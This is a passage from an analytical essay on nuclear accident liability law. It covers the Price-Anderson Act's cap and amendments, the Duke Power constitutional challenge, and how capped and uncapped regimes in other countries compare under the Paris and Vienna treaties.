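The Act requires a political process for losses above the cap. The NRC must survey the damage and report to Congress. Within 90 days of a court's finding that claims may exceed the limit, the President must estimate the excess, suggest sources of money and submit at least one plan to compensate victims in full. Special rules help bring the plan to a vote in the Senate. If a committee has not acted after 20 days, a senator who supports the plan can move to take it from the committee, and debate on the plan itself is limited to ten hours.

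Dobbins describes the provision as a promise by Congress to take whatever action is necessary to provide "full and prompt compensation". But Congress would decide what was necessary. The Act sets aside no money, and the President's plan is approved only if the Senate passes a resolution within 60 days of session. A future Congress could change the law. After a disaster, the political pressure to help would be enormous, and Congress might well pay everything, so the family with the ruined house would have good reason to expect help. They would still have no legal right to the missing $335,000.

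Congress could raise the extra money from the nuclear industry rather than from taxpayers in general. The Act expressly leaves it free to impose a special charge on reactor licensees, and the President must consider taxes on the industry among other sources. The cap therefore protects operators from larger court judgments but does not prevent Congress from taxing them later.

### Small reactors

Reactors under 100 megawatts do not belong to the industry pool. The NRC requires each to carry between $4.5 million and $74 million of insurance, set by a formula based on its capacity and the local population. Above that, the federal government indemnifies the operator for up to $500 million, and the liability cap is between $504.5 million and $560 million. Unlike the retrospective premium, these federal limits do not rise with inflation.

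The fund for a large reactor would easily cover an accident that caused $2 billion in damage. If the same damage occurred at a small reactor, victims would be at least $1.44 billion short unless Congress acted. A small reactor contains less radioactive material, so it is much less likely to cause that much damage, but if it did, its neighbours would need the money just as much.

The 100-megawatt threshold applies to each reactor, so a fairly large plant made up of small reactors can stay below it. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a plant with six 77-megawatt NuScale reactors, which would produce 462 megawatts in total but be covered by a single policy of up to $74 million. Reactors of 100 to 300 megawatts join the pool, but those at the same site can count as one reactor if they total no more than 1,300 megawatts. Counted as one, six 120-megawatt reactors would owe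 at most $165.9 million after an accident instead of $995.6 million.

These rules matter more now that companies plan to build such reactors. The Congressional Research Service's 2026 list of projects includes an 80-megawatt reactor in Texas, which is below the threshold; a 300-megawatt reactor in Tennessee, which is at the upper limit for grouping; and two 340-megawatt reactors in Michigan, which are too large to be grouped.

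The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is trying to license new reactor designs faster. An optional licensing route for advanced reactors took effect on April 29, 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*. In May, the NRC published a proposal, *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), for rapid licensing and "high-volume deployment" of very small reactors. Data centres are among the intended users, according to Acharya's *NRC proposed rule aims for speedier microreactor licensing* (2026).

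Both measures also amend Part 140, the NRC's rules on nuclear insurance. The Health Physics Society's *NRC Proposed Rules and HPS Section Assignments* (2026) lists no separate overhaul of Part 140 among the planned proposals. The NRC cannot change the 100-megawatt threshold or the $500 million federal indemnity, because Congress wrote both into the Act. Building many reactors below the threshold would add places where an accident could happen without adding contributors to the pool.

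The NRC can require small reactors to carry more insurance, and by early 2025 it was studying ways to increase their cover. But victims would benefit only if the NRC required more than $560 million. Once the required insurance exceeds $60 million, each extra dollar reduces the federal indemnity by a dollar, so the total available stays at $560 million. Raising the requirement from $74 million to $200 million would save taxpayers up to $126 million after an accident but give victims nothing more.

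### Government contractors

Private companies run laboratories, weapons plants and waste sites for the Department of Energy. The Act requires the department to indemnify them against claims from the public, up to $16.6 billion per accident in the United States, a limit set by an inflation adjustment in 2023. The department may require a contractor to carry some insurance, or it may cover the contractor's entire liability. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the federal government would ultimately pay the damages.

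After a $100 billion accident at one of these sites, taxpayers would owe $16.6 billion and the other $83.4 billion would have no assigned payer. Victims would receive almost the same amount as the neighbours of a large commercial reactor, but from taxpayers instead of the industry. This is state underwriting in the strict sense, because the government takes on a company's liability. For large commercial reactors, the government limits liability and makes the industry insure itself, and any money the government provides is mostly a temporary advance.

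The contractor's protection covers even gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Brown (2021), in *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act*, reports that Congress considered excluding such conduct in 1957 and before the 1988 extension, but declined both times. Instead, the department can fine contractors for breaking safety rules, and their directors and employees can face criminal charges for knowing and wilful violations. A nonprofit contractor's fines cannot exceed its management fee under the contract. Courts cannot award punitive damages against an indemnified contractor, because taxpayers would have to pay them.

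Brown defends the arrangement by arguing that capable companies would otherwise refuse the work, leaving the government to use its own employees or hire less competent firms that couldn't pay damages. Contractors commissioned Brown's study and have an obvious interest in this argument. Still, the work is the government's own, and if federal employees did it, the public would expect the government to answer for their accidents. Keating's principle that those who benefit from an activity should bear its costs also gives taxpayers a better reason to pay for accidents at a weapons plant than at a commercial reactor. The cost so far has been small. Brown counts only two substantial settlements in more than 60 years, one for about $78 million over the Fernald site in Ohio.

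### The defenders' case

The American Nuclear Society, a professional association that supports the Act, lists public protection as one of the law's two main purposes. The Act's provisions do a good deal to achieve this. If an operator goes bankrupt, other reactor owners still owe their retrospective premiums. In a serious accident, victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless. Insurers can pay emergency aid immediately without requiring families to give up the rest of their claims.

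The fund is also much larger than most single companies could provide. Suppose the operator in the $100 billion accident had $5 billion of assets left, $500 million of insurance and no industry pool behind it. With unlimited liability, its victims could collect at most $5.5 billion, and only after proving their case and competing with the company's other creditors. They would clearly do better under the Act's capped scheme, which would provide about $16.3 billion.

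Not every company's liability is so limited. Dobbins notes that BP agreed to pay $20.8 billion to settle civil claims over the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. That is more than the entire American nuclear industry would owe after one accident at a large reactor.

A legislature could also keep the industry pool and make the operator pay above it. In the example, the operator's $5 billion would be added to the $16.3 billion, and victims could receive up to $21.3 billion.

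Defenders reply that companies accept the duty to pay for one another's accidents only because their own liability is limited. The Congressional Research Service reports that the nuclear industry still considers the limits a prerequisite for building any new reactor in the United States. The wording of the Act cannot establish whether companies would refuse to build without them.

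## The record of Congress and the courts: why liability was limited

During congressional hearings in 1956 and 1957, Francis McCune, a vice president of General Electric, said he would recommend halting work on the Dresden nuclear station if Congress adjourned without passing suitable liability legislation. Other executives gave similar warnings, and Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957. Their testimony is the most direct evidence that private companies would not have built American reactors without a cap. But an industry seeking protection has an incentive to say it cannot proceed without it. Twenty years later, a lawsuit gave one utility the opposite incentive, to say it could proceed without the protection.

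### From wartime contracts to a $560 million ceiling

The government covered companies' nuclear liability before there was a nuclear power industry. Brown traces the practice to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The companies that ran its factories could not buy ordinary insurance for the work, so the War Department promised to cover their losses. Those companies were working on a government project. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and run their own reactors with a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated nuclear power before the NRC.

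Insurers offered these companies only about $60 million of cover for each plant. They had almost no accidents to judge the risk by, and Dobbins reports that estimates at the time put the possible losses at ten or a hundred times that amount. Elmer Lindseth, president of a Cleveland electric company, told Congress that private development faced a "formidable roadblock" without adequate insurance or indemnity. Charles Weaver of Westinghouse said his company could not go ahead with a test reactor in Pennsylvania unless financial protection was reasonably available. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the committee that nothing else it could do would speed up nuclear power as much. A federal judge later quoted all this testimony in *Carolina Environmental Study Group*, the 1977 decision against the cap.

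The protection the witnesses wanted did not have to be a cap. Lindseth asked for insurance or indemnity in adequate amounts, and a federal promise to pay every claim would have satisfied him without leaving any loss on the victims. The testimony is good evidence that companies wanted someone else to bear the catastrophic part of the risk, but not that victims had to bear it. A ceiling on all payments protected the Treasury as well as the companies.

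Congress chose the amount of federal cover before it had a thorough estimate of the possible damage. In 1956 a member of the Atomic Energy Commission's staff complained of an "appalling lack of scientific analysis" of what a runaway reactor might do. James Ramey, staff director of the congressional committee on atomic energy, worked out the figure with Senator Clinton Anderson, one of the Act's two sponsors. They settled on $500 million because, according to a history that Dobbins quotes, it was the "halfway point between zero and a billion dollars".

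One scientific estimate gave the figure some support. H. M. Parker and J. W. Healy, of the government's nuclear site at Hanford, calculated that a full release of radioactive material from a mid-sized reactor would cause $56 million to $220 million in damage and 200 to 5,000 early deaths. The maximum damage came to about $500 million when scaled up to the commercial reactors that Congress expected. Anderson, who did not claim that the limit was scientific, said he had wanted a figure that "would not frighten the country or the Congress to death" and would still solve the problem facing the makers of reactor parts.

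In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission published WASH-740, a fuller study by Brookhaven National Laboratory. The Brookhaven scientists estimated the consequences if half of a reactor's fission products, the radioactive remains of split atoms, escaped. They put the odds of this at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and the property damage at between $500,000 and $7 billion. In the worst case, 3,400 people would die immediately and 43,000 would suffer radiation injuries, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Judges as Statesmen* (1978). The reactor in the study was one-sixth to one-eighth the size of those standard by 1978.

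Congress kept the $500 million figure anyway. With $60 million of private insurance, it would have covered 8% of the worst-case property damage, even if nothing had been paid for deaths and injuries. Congress now had official figures for how far short the fund might fall, and could no longer assume that it would cover every possible accident. A legislator could still reasonably have argued that almost any real accident would be much smaller than the worst case.

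The insurance and the federal money together formed the $560 million ceiling, above which nobody owed anything. The Act's stated purpose was "to protect the public and to encourage the development of the atomic energy industry". The federal money served both aims, since it compensated victims and relieved companies, but the aims conflicted above the ceiling, where companies were protected by denying victims the right to collect.

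### Who gained from each amendment

In 1965 Congress extended the Act for ten years. Under the original scheme, a family could go unpaid even when the fund had plenty of money, because some states might have required proof of carelessness and deadlines for suing differed between states. Brown explains that many people resisted replacing state law with a new federal law of accidents. In 1966 Congress therefore required the companies to give up their main defences after a serious release of radiation. This moved losses from victims to insurers and the government, but only up to the ceiling.

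The 1975 amendments moved losses from taxpayers to reactor owners. By 1978, 67 reactors were operating, and after an accident their owners could owe $5 million per reactor, or $335 million in total. Together, these payments and private insurance, which had grown to $140 million, reduced the government's share from $500 million to $85 million. Once 84 reactors were running, the government would owe nothing, and each additional reactor would raise the liability cap by $5 million.

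The 1988 amendments were the first to provide much more money for the victims of a very large accident. They raised the limit for a large reactor from about $715 million to about $7.3 billion, all of it from the industry and its insurers. If the $5 billion accident in the earlier examples had happened under each version of the Act, the loss would have fallen as follows:

| Version of the Act | Reactor owners and their insurers | Federal government | Victims, unless Congress acted |
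|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $0.06 billion | $0.5 billion | $4.44 billion |
| 1975, as it stood in 1978 | $0.475 billion | $0.085 billion | $4.44 billion |
| 1988 | $5 billion | $0 | $0 |

If the accident cost each of 100,000 households $50,000, each would have received $5,600 under the 1957 Act and the same amount in 1978, when it bought less than half as much. The 1975 amendments expanded the protection of the public, as Brown writes every amendment did, but only in smaller ways. They gave victims of a serious release 20 years to sue instead of ten and added an express promise that Congress would review losses above the ceiling.

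Dobbins notes that the 1988 limit finally reached the worst-case damage estimate in WASH-740. But consumer prices had roughly quadrupled since 1957, so the limit would have covered only about a quarter of that damage at 1988 prices.

The 2005 renewal ran to the end of 2025 and kept the same basic arrangement of insurance and an industry pool for large reactors. It also set the indemnity for the Department of Energy's contractors at $10 billion. In 2024 Congress extended the Act to the end of 2065.

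### Why a ten-year measure lasted

In a 1957 report, a House committee hoped that the limit would be necessary for only ten years. Companies would no longer have needed the limit if insurers had learned enough in that time to cover the whole risk. But the insurance available for each plant barely kept up with inflation over the first two decades, and it has since fallen behind. Insurers offered $60 million in 1957, which would be well over $600 million today, and they now offer $500 million per site. The cap itself may affect how much cover insurers offer, as Dobbins noted, so these figures do not prove that the risk is uninsurable.

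The way the Act expires has also helped keep it in force. A reactor licensed while the Act is in force keeps its coverage for as long as it operates. Letting the Act lapse would therefore not have increased the liability of existing plants' owners or benefited the plants' neighbours. It would mainly have affected new reactors, whose builders said they could not proceed without the Act. Under the 2024 extension, a reactor licensed in 2065 that ran for 60 years would still have a liability cap in 2125.

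Supporters could also argue that ending the Act would hurt victims. In 1987 the Senate Energy Committee said that failure to extend it would mean "substantially less protection for the public" because compensation would be less predictable, slower and possibly inadequate. By then the Act contained both the cap and the provisions that helped victims, including the industry pool and the waiver of defences. This was a strong argument against letting the whole Act expire, but it did not show that Congress had to keep the cap to keep the rest.

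The cap also became easier for Congress to defend once the industry pool replaced federal money. The Congressional Research Service reports that supporters cite the system's low cost to taxpayers. Low cost answers taxpayers' objections but not those of victims whose losses exceed the pool.

The authority to cover new reactors lapsed several times. The longest recent gap, from the end of 2003 to August 2005, is a poor test of whether companies would build without the Act. Dobbins observes that few new plants had started operating since the late 1980s, so companies might not have built during the lapse even with the cap in place. They could also expect Congress to renew the Act, as it had before.

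### The neighbours of two Duke Power plants

In the 1970s Duke Power was building two nuclear plants near Charlotte, North Carolina, a city of nearly 300,000 people. The McGuire plant was about 17 miles from the city, and the Catawba plant was a similar distance away in another direction. About 1.5 million people lived within 50 miles of each plant. A group of neighbours, some living within half a mile of a reactor, asked a federal court to declare the liability cap unconstitutional. They did not seek damages or an order to stop construction.

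The group had tried and failed to block McGuire's construction permit, and some members opposed nuclear power in general. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Accidents and Bookies* (1977), opponents of nuclear power saw the Act as its "fulcrum". The plaintiffs therefore had two aims that could conflict, since people who expect to live beside a reactor want generous compensation after an accident, while people who want no reactor may prefer a ruling that makes it impossible to finance.

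Judge James McMillan heard four days of evidence in 1976, most of it about how likely a serious accident was. The NRC relied on its 1975 *Reactor Safety Study*, which put the chance of a core melt, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts, at one in 20,000 a year for each reactor. The study estimated that an average core melt would cause $400 million in property damage and probably no more than one immediate death. The worst case, with a chance of one in a billion a year, would cause 3,300 immediate deaths and $14 billion in property damage.

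The average figure was below the $560 million ceiling, but it did not include compensation for illness. The same study predicted about 400 later cancer deaths after an average core melt. By then, some American courts were awarding more than $1 million for a death. At $1 million each, these deaths would have brought the total to $800 million, if the families could have proved that radiation caused them.

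Henry Kendall, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, testified for the neighbours that the study underestimated the chance of a core melt by a factor of about ten. The Environmental Protection Agency had concluded that the study understated the risk by a factor of one to several hundred. McMillan declined to choose between the estimates. "The court is not a bookie," he wrote. It was enough for him that an accident costing more than $560 million was a real possibility, and he said a responsible government or business does not place that kind of risk on bystanders.

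### Would Duke have built the plants without the Act?

To challenge a statute in federal court, people must have standing, which means that the statute injures them and a ruling in their favour would help them. No accident had happened, so nobody had yet lost any compensation. The neighbours relied partly on harm that the plants would cause in normal operation, including small releases of radiation and lake water as warm as 95 degrees Fahrenheit in summer. But the Act caused that harm only if the plants depended on it.

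Opponents of nuclear power therefore had to prove the industry's own argument that it would not build plants without the liability limit. They gave McMillan the testimony of 1956 and 1957 and similar statements from 1975, when Congress was considering whether to extend the Act. Duke now had a reason to say the opposite, because the neighbours would have no case if Duke would have built the plants without the limit.

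Duke's vice president, W. S. Lee, testified that the company would "attempt to" go ahead without the Act and that he would personally recommend doing so. But he was unsure whether investors and suppliers would agree, and several suppliers had already told him they required the Act's protection. Duke had written much the same to Congress, saying that it considered the risk tiny but that others needed reassurance. Its position stayed fairly consistent although its interest had changed, which makes its account more credible than a plain warning that nobody would build without the Act.

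The suppliers' statements from 1975 support the same conclusion. Ingersoll-Rand, which made key components, said it would have to withdraw unless its liability was limited. Fred R. Rippy, whose small firm believed it was the only supplier of certain tiny parts, said he would probably stop bidding for the work. These statements also served the suppliers' interests, but they make economic sense, because a firm that earns a few thousand dollars from a plant has little reason to accept even a small chance of a claim that would ruin it.

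Such a firm needs protection from lawsuits, and legal channelling like that in the Paris treaty can provide it without a cap. The most convincing part of the industry's testimony therefore supports channelling more than it supports a limit on what victims receive.

Utilities and the largest suppliers had a stronger reason to want a limit on total liability. The engineering company Bechtel warned that unlimited liability might damage some utilities' credit enough to make new plants imprudent. But a representative of the electric utilities told Congress it was "not at all clear" how the Act's expiry would affect utilities' ability to raise capital. According to a paper from the industry's association, some utilities said they would keep ordering plants without the Act, but probably not all of them would be able to pay for the plants.

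McMillan concluded that without the Act, power companies would "probably" be unable to obtain the finance, supplies and design skills they needed. He also found a substantial likelihood that Duke could not finish and run the two plants. His findings concern the American market in the 1970s, when companies had relied on the Act for almost two decades and no comparable protection was available to replace it. They do not show that a differently designed law, with channelling and full compensation, would have stopped construction.

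### McMillan's reasons for striking down the cap

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take life, liberty or property without due process of law. McMillan held that the cap violated this guarantee because it let a nuclear accident destroy lives and property without reasonable certainty of just compensation. He found no rational relation between the $560 million limit and the possible damage. The limit applied even if the operator had been grossly negligent or acted deliberately. McMillan thought it would tend to weaken safety, although he accepted that a meltdown would be a severe blow to the company.

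The Act's defenders described the cap as part of a fair exchange in which victims gave up the right to unlimited damages but received an assured fund and no longer had to prove fault. McMillan thought the companies had given up almost nothing. North Carolina courts already applied strict liability to blasting and other dangerous activities, following *Rylands v. Fletcher*, the English reservoir case on which Fletcher later built his theory of nonreciprocal risk. The courts would very probably have applied it to a reactor too. McMillan quoted a North Carolina decision under which the law places the risk on "the person who introduces peril into the community".

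McMillan also rejected a comparison with international air travel, where a treaty limited what an airline owed for a passenger's death. A passenger could choose to stay at home, whereas the neighbour of a reactor "has no option at all". His reasoning is close to Fletcher's, though he did not use the word "nonreciprocal". The company created the danger, and the neighbours had not agreed to it and gained no special advantage from it.

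His second ground was equal protection, the principle that the government must not treat similar people differently without good reason. He reasoned that Congress had encouraged nuclear power to benefit the whole country but had put the cost of an accident on "an arbitrarily chosen segment of society", the people it injured. They would bear the loss because they lived where the radiation happened to fall, although they were least able to afford it.

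McMillan said Congress could have avoided this result by making all nuclear power companies contribute to a pool, so that their shareholders and customers paid, or by paying victims from the federal treasury. Congress had created a pool two years earlier, but it counted the pool's money toward the liability ceiling, so the pool replaced federal money instead of adding to it.

### The Supreme Court's answers

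The case went straight to the Supreme Court as *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group*. Ohio's attorney general filed a brief urging the justices to uphold McMillan's decision. In June 1978 they reversed it unanimously, although three of them thought the Court should not have decided the constitutional question.

Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for the majority, which agreed that the neighbours could sue. The majority also accepted McMillan's finding that the plants depended on the Act, since it did not consider that finding "clearly erroneous". Higher courts usually apply this lenient standard when they review a trial judge's findings of fact. The majority did not independently conclude that the industry needed a cap.

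The neighbours had asked for a stricter due process test because the Act affected so many lives, but the majority treated the Act as "a classic example of an economic regulation". Courts presume that such laws are constitutional and strike them down only if Congress acted arbitrarily or irrationally. Under this lenient test, a law does not have to be fair to everyone or better than the alternatives, so McMillan's two proposals had little bearing on the ruling.

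The majority then took up McMillan's objection to the amount. Burger wrote that "no one can ever know" whether $560 million would cover every conceivable accident, so any figure would be partly arbitrary. The Court regarded the sum as a "starting point" because Congress had promised to review larger losses. That phrase reasonably describes how Congress later treated the limit, which it eventually raised. It is less reassuring for someone injured before the increase because, as Dobbins observes, nothing in the opinion suggests that the Court would force Congress to pay.

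The US Supreme Court also rejected McMillan's concern about safety. It reasoned that the cap did not weaken the government's review of licence applications and that the utility would probably suffer the largest damages in an accident. The trial figures support the second point only for some accidents. The two reactors at McGuire cost about $1 billion together, so the loss of one might roughly match the $400 million of property damage from an average core melt. In the worst case, outsiders would lose $14 billion, many times the cost of the whole plant.

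The majority held that the Act provided a "reasonably just substitute" for the right to sue for full damages, so it did not decide whether the Constitution requires one. Victims would have a fund of $560 million, a waiver of defences and the promise of further action by Congress. At the US Supreme Court hearing in March, a lawyer defending the Act had conceded that it "removed the common law remedy of unlimited liability". But the Court thought that remedy might be worth little against a company that could not pay.

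Whether the exchange was fair depends on the size of the accident. If an accident caused $500 million in damage, the Act would have guaranteed full payment, while a lawsuit without it might have exhausted a smaller company's resources. If the damage was $7 billion, victims would have collected 8%, and a large utility and its suppliers might have been able to pay more without the cap. The same families faced both risks, so the better bargain for them depended on how likely each accident was, which neither court was willing to settle.

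The neighbours chose not to press their equal protection argument before the Supreme Court, but the majority rejected it anyway. It held that encouraging private nuclear power was ample justification for treating people injured in nuclear accidents differently from people injured in other ways. McMillan had also compared the victims with the rest of the country, which would benefit from nuclear power without bearing the uncovered losses. The majority showed that Congress had a rational purpose, but did not explain why the people nearest the plant should bear so much of the cost of achieving it.

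### Later criticism of the ruling

The Environmental Law Reporter accused the majority of bending the rules on standing to save the Act. The neighbours had qualified to sue because of warm water and routine radiation, but their constitutional argument concerned unpaid damages after a catastrophe. Earlier cases had required a connection between the injury and the legal right at stake, and the majority declined to require one here. It also ruled on equal protection without full argument from the parties, which added to the impression that it was determined to settle the matter. The journal did agree that waiting for a disaster before deciding whether the cap was valid would achieve little.

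Dobbins considers the ruling a routine use of the ordinary due process test but doubts that its reasoning still holds. The Court assumed that a young industry needed the liability limit. He argues that Congress has not directly examined that assumption since, despite the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima.

The cap would be easier to defend today in one respect, because the Act is now a better substitute for a lawsuit. The fund for a large reactor is about $16.3 billion, nearly six times the 1978 ceiling after inflation, so it would pay victims in full in many accidents that would have exhausted the old fund. But the larger fund also weakens the original reason for the cap. In 1957 companies said they could not accept liability beyond $60 million of insurance without federal help. The industry as a whole has since accepted liability for more than $16 billion, and its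 existing plants have kept running.

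## Comparison between countries: capped and uncapped nuclear liability

In 1961 Japan made nuclear reactor operators liable for accidents without limit. Fifty years later, its electricity companies were running 54 reactors. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that private companies will build reactors only if the law caps their liability. But Japanese operators had other kinds of protection, and most countries with nuclear power capped liability, often in line with an international treaty.

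### The Paris treaty and its Brussels supplement

Until the end of 2021, the Paris Convention required its members to make nuclear operators liable for a minimum of only 5 million special drawing rights (SDR), a unit of account that the International Monetary Fund bases on several currencies. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear liability protocols ratified to strengthen compensation rights* (2021) put this at about €6 million. Many members had set higher limits. On 1 January 2022, an amendment raised the minimum to €700 million, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *New treaties to strengthen rights of people affected by nuclear accidents* (2021).

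A member may set a higher limit or none at all. The treaty's current terms appear in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Unofficial Consolidated Texts of the Paris and Brussels Supplementary Conventions as Amended* (2005). They require an operator with limited liability to carry insurance or other security for the full amount of its liability. If an operator's liability is unlimited, the government must set the amount of security, normally at €700 million or more. The government must also pay valid claims up to €700 million if the operator's security is missing or too small.

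Under the Paris treaty, claims for death or injury normally expire 30 years after the accident, and claims for property and other losses after ten. The American Act sets no such final deadline. Treaty members may also require people to sue within three years of learning about the damage and who is liable for it. Under the treaty, claims generally go to the country where the accident happened, which must choose a single court to hear them. Foreign victims therefore have to sue abroad, though their own government can sue for them.

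Most members also belong to the Brussels Supplementary Convention, which adds public money. Compensation comes in three tiers (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2022). The operator pays the first €700 million, the country where the reactor stands pays the next €500 million, and the convention's members together pay another €300 million, for a total of €1.5 billion. If a country sets a higher limit for its operators, its own tier shrinks, and it disappears once the limit reaches €1.2 billion.

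The members divide the last €300 million according to the heat output of their reactors (65%) and the size of their economies (35%), so countries that create more of the risk pay more. Countries without reactors also pay, so Danish taxpayers would have to contribute after a large accident in France.

France uses the minimum figures. Suppose the earlier accident happened there and cost 100,000 households €50,000 each. The operator would pay 14% of the €5 billion in damage, France 10% and the Brussels members together 6%. No one would be assigned to pay the other 70%, so each household would receive €15,000 and be left with a €35,000 loss unless France voted more money.

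Some victims could claim even less. The French plant at Cattenom is close to Luxembourg, which has no reactors and has joined neither treaty. Victims in Luxembourg could still claim a share of the operator's €700 million, because the Paris treaty covers non-member countries without reactors. But they could not claim the Brussels money, which is only for victims in countries that have joined the supplement. They would have a claim on less than half of the fund, even though their country imposes no nuclear risk in return. Luxembourg could fix this by joining, but it would then have to help pay for other countries' accidents.

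### The Vienna treaty and the supplementary fund

The Vienna Convention of 1963 has members in eastern Europe, Latin America and elsewhere. It lets a country limit an operator's liability to no less than $5 million at the 1963 gold price of $35 an ounce, so the minimum is always worth about 143,000 ounces of gold. Countries have applied it very differently. Mexico's limit is 100 million pesos, or about $5 million in today's money, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026).

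A 1997 revision of the Vienna Convention raised the minimum guaranteed sum for countries that accept it. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Consolidated Text of the Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* (1997) lets these countries either make the operator liable for SDR 300 million, about €370 million at the December 2021 exchange rate, or make it liable for SDR 150 million and pay the other half from public funds. For a low-risk installation, the operator's share can fall to SDR 5 million if the state pays the rest, which is 98% of the guaranteed sum.

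The revised Vienna treaty has the same basic time limits for claims as the Paris treaty (30 years for death and injury, 10 for other losses) and also sends claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened. It has no shared international layer of compensation, but a separate treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, provides one. That convention took effect in 2015 and is open to members of both older treaties and to countries that belong to neither, such as the United States, Japan, Canada and India. The UK joined it on 1 January 2026 while remaining in the Paris and Brussels system.

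Each member of the supplementary convention must ensure that at least SDR 300 million is available domestically, from the operator or the state. If that is not enough, all members contribute to a shared fund, which totals SDR 117.9 million according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's table. According to the IAEA, more than 90% of the money comes from countries with nuclear power, in proportion to their capacity, and the poorest countries without it pay nothing. Half of the fund is reserved for victims outside the country where the accident happened. Only one country's courts can hear the claims. Members that belong to an older treaty keep its time limits, while the others follow an annex with a basic limit of ten years.

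The national minimum and the whole shared fund would together cover only about a tenth of a €5 billion loss. The treaties do more to settle who must pay, which court decides and whether foreigners receive equal treatment than to fund compensation after a disaster.

### Countries that set no limit

None of the treaties requires a cap on the operator's liability. The table below shows what several countries have chosen for large power reactors. The figures come from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, except for India's, which reflect a law passed in December 2025. The agency last checked the Austrian entry in 2016 and most of the others between 2022 and 2026. "Brussels members" and "supplementary fund" refer to the two shared international layers.

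| Country | Operator's limit | Security required | State layer | Who pays the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | None | ¥120 billion | Whatever parliament votes | Operator's other assets and supplementary fund, then victims |
| Germany | None | €2.5 billion | Fills gaps in the security, up to €2.5 billion in total | Operator's other assets and Brussels members (€300 million), then victims |
| Switzerland | None | €1.2 billion | None if the security pays in full | Operator's other assets and Brussels members (€300 million), then victims |
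| Finland | None for damage in Finland; €1.2 billion for damage abroad | €1.2 billion | None if the security pays in full | Operator's other assets (for damage in Finland) and Brussels members (€300 million), then victims |
| Austria | None | €406 million | None listed | Operator's other assets and possibly suppliers, then victims |
| France | €700 million | €700 million | €500 million | Brussels members (€300 million), then victims |
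| United Kingdom | €1.1 billion, rising to €1.2 billion in 2027 | Same as the limit | €100 million | Brussels members (€300 million) and supplementary fund, then victims |
| Netherlands | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion | Up to a total of €3.2 billion | Brussels members (€300 million), then victims |
| Canada | C$1 billion | C$1 billion | Only what Parliament votes | Supplementary fund, then victims |
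| India | INR 1 billion to INR 30 billion, depending on the reactor | Same as the limit, with an exemption for central government plants | The difference up to SDR 300 million | Supplementary fund, then victims |

Many other countries in the agency's list, such as Cuba and Bolivia, also have unlimited liability, but only because no law limits it. Cuba and Bolivia have no nuclear power stations, so they don't show whether companies will build them under unlimited liability.

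Even without a cap, victims can be sure only of the required security. Japan requires ¥120 billion, or roughly €0.7 billion, which is about as much as the French operator's whole liability. Leaving aside international funds and any extra money from parliament, victims in France are guaranteed €1.2 billion, while victims in Japan are guaranteed €0.7 billion and can also claim the operator's remaining assets. Japanese victims would do better than French ones only if those assets exceeded about €0.5 billion.

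The comparison supports the defenders of caps, but a country can have both guaranteed money and unlimited liability. Switzerland requires as much security as the French state and operator guarantee together, and it holds the operator liable for any damage above that amount. The Netherlands caps the operator's liability, and the state pays much more above the cap. That is close to the public compensation Fletcher proposed, although a €5 billion accident would exhaust the Dutch money too.

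Germany required €2.5 billion in security, more than any other country in the table. The plants' owners insured only about €256 million of this and jointly guaranteed the rest. They agreed to pay for one another's accidents even though their own liability was unlimited, which defenders of the American cap say companies would not do. The total was much smaller than the American pool, however.

German taxpayers also carried part of the risk, which shows that an operator with uncapped liability can still have state underwriting. Insurers there do not cover some causes of damage, including grave natural disasters. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2024) reports that when the operator's financial security does not pay out, the state provides up to €2.5 billion in total and can reclaim it from the operator only in certain cases.

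Sweden also has unlimited liability, but how much foreign victims can claim depends partly on whether their country imposes nuclear risk in return. Victims in Sweden, its Nordic neighbours and any country without nuclear installations can claim without limit. Victims in other countries can claim only as much as their own country's law would give Swedes. Finland sets no limit on what its operators owe its own residents, but it limits what they owe for damage abroad, even in countries that could never cause nuclear damage in Finland.

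### Austria keeps suppliers liable

The uncapped countries with nuclear power still channel liability to the operator, but Austria does not. Its 1999 law makes the operator strictly liable without limit and lets victims sue others, such as the maker of a defective part, under the ordinary rules. In the earlier example of the faulty valve, the family could sue both the plant's operator and the valve's manufacturer.

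Austria signed the Paris treaty but never ratified it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026), a study of liability for cross-border harm, reports that Austria and Germany contested the principle of channelling during the drafting. Objections included that the whole burden could be more than a plant could bear, and that channelling put efficient compensation ahead of justice because a negligent supplier would escape liability. The two countries, together with Greece, reserved the right to keep other parties liable if the operator or the state paid for those parties' insurance, which would have been economic channelling of the American kind.

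Austria has never had to attract investment in a nuclear power station under its liability rule. It built one at Zwentendorf, but voters rejected it in a 1978 referendum and it never opened. A country that faces risk from its neighbours' reactors but has no operating reactors of its own has every reason to want unlimited liability and as many defendants as possible, and it gives up nothing by writing them into law. Collecting damages would be harder, because under the Paris treaty an operator has no liability outside the treaty's own rules. A court in Slovenia, say, would therefore have good reason not to enforce an Austrian judgment against a Slovenian plant.

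### India and the suppliers

India, which did want to build reactors, tried a milder version of supplier liability. In 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to an Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, which settled the claims in 1989 for $470 million. Many Indians thought this was far too little. Anger over Bhopal was still strong when Parliament debated nuclear liability in 2010, and members insisted that foreign suppliers should not escape in the same way.

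India's Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of 2010 capped the operator's liability at INR 15 billion, about $170 million. But once the operator had paid, it could recover the money from a supplier whose defective equipment or poor service had caused the accident. It had this right even if their contract did not mention it, according to an analysis on the legal publisher Mondaq.

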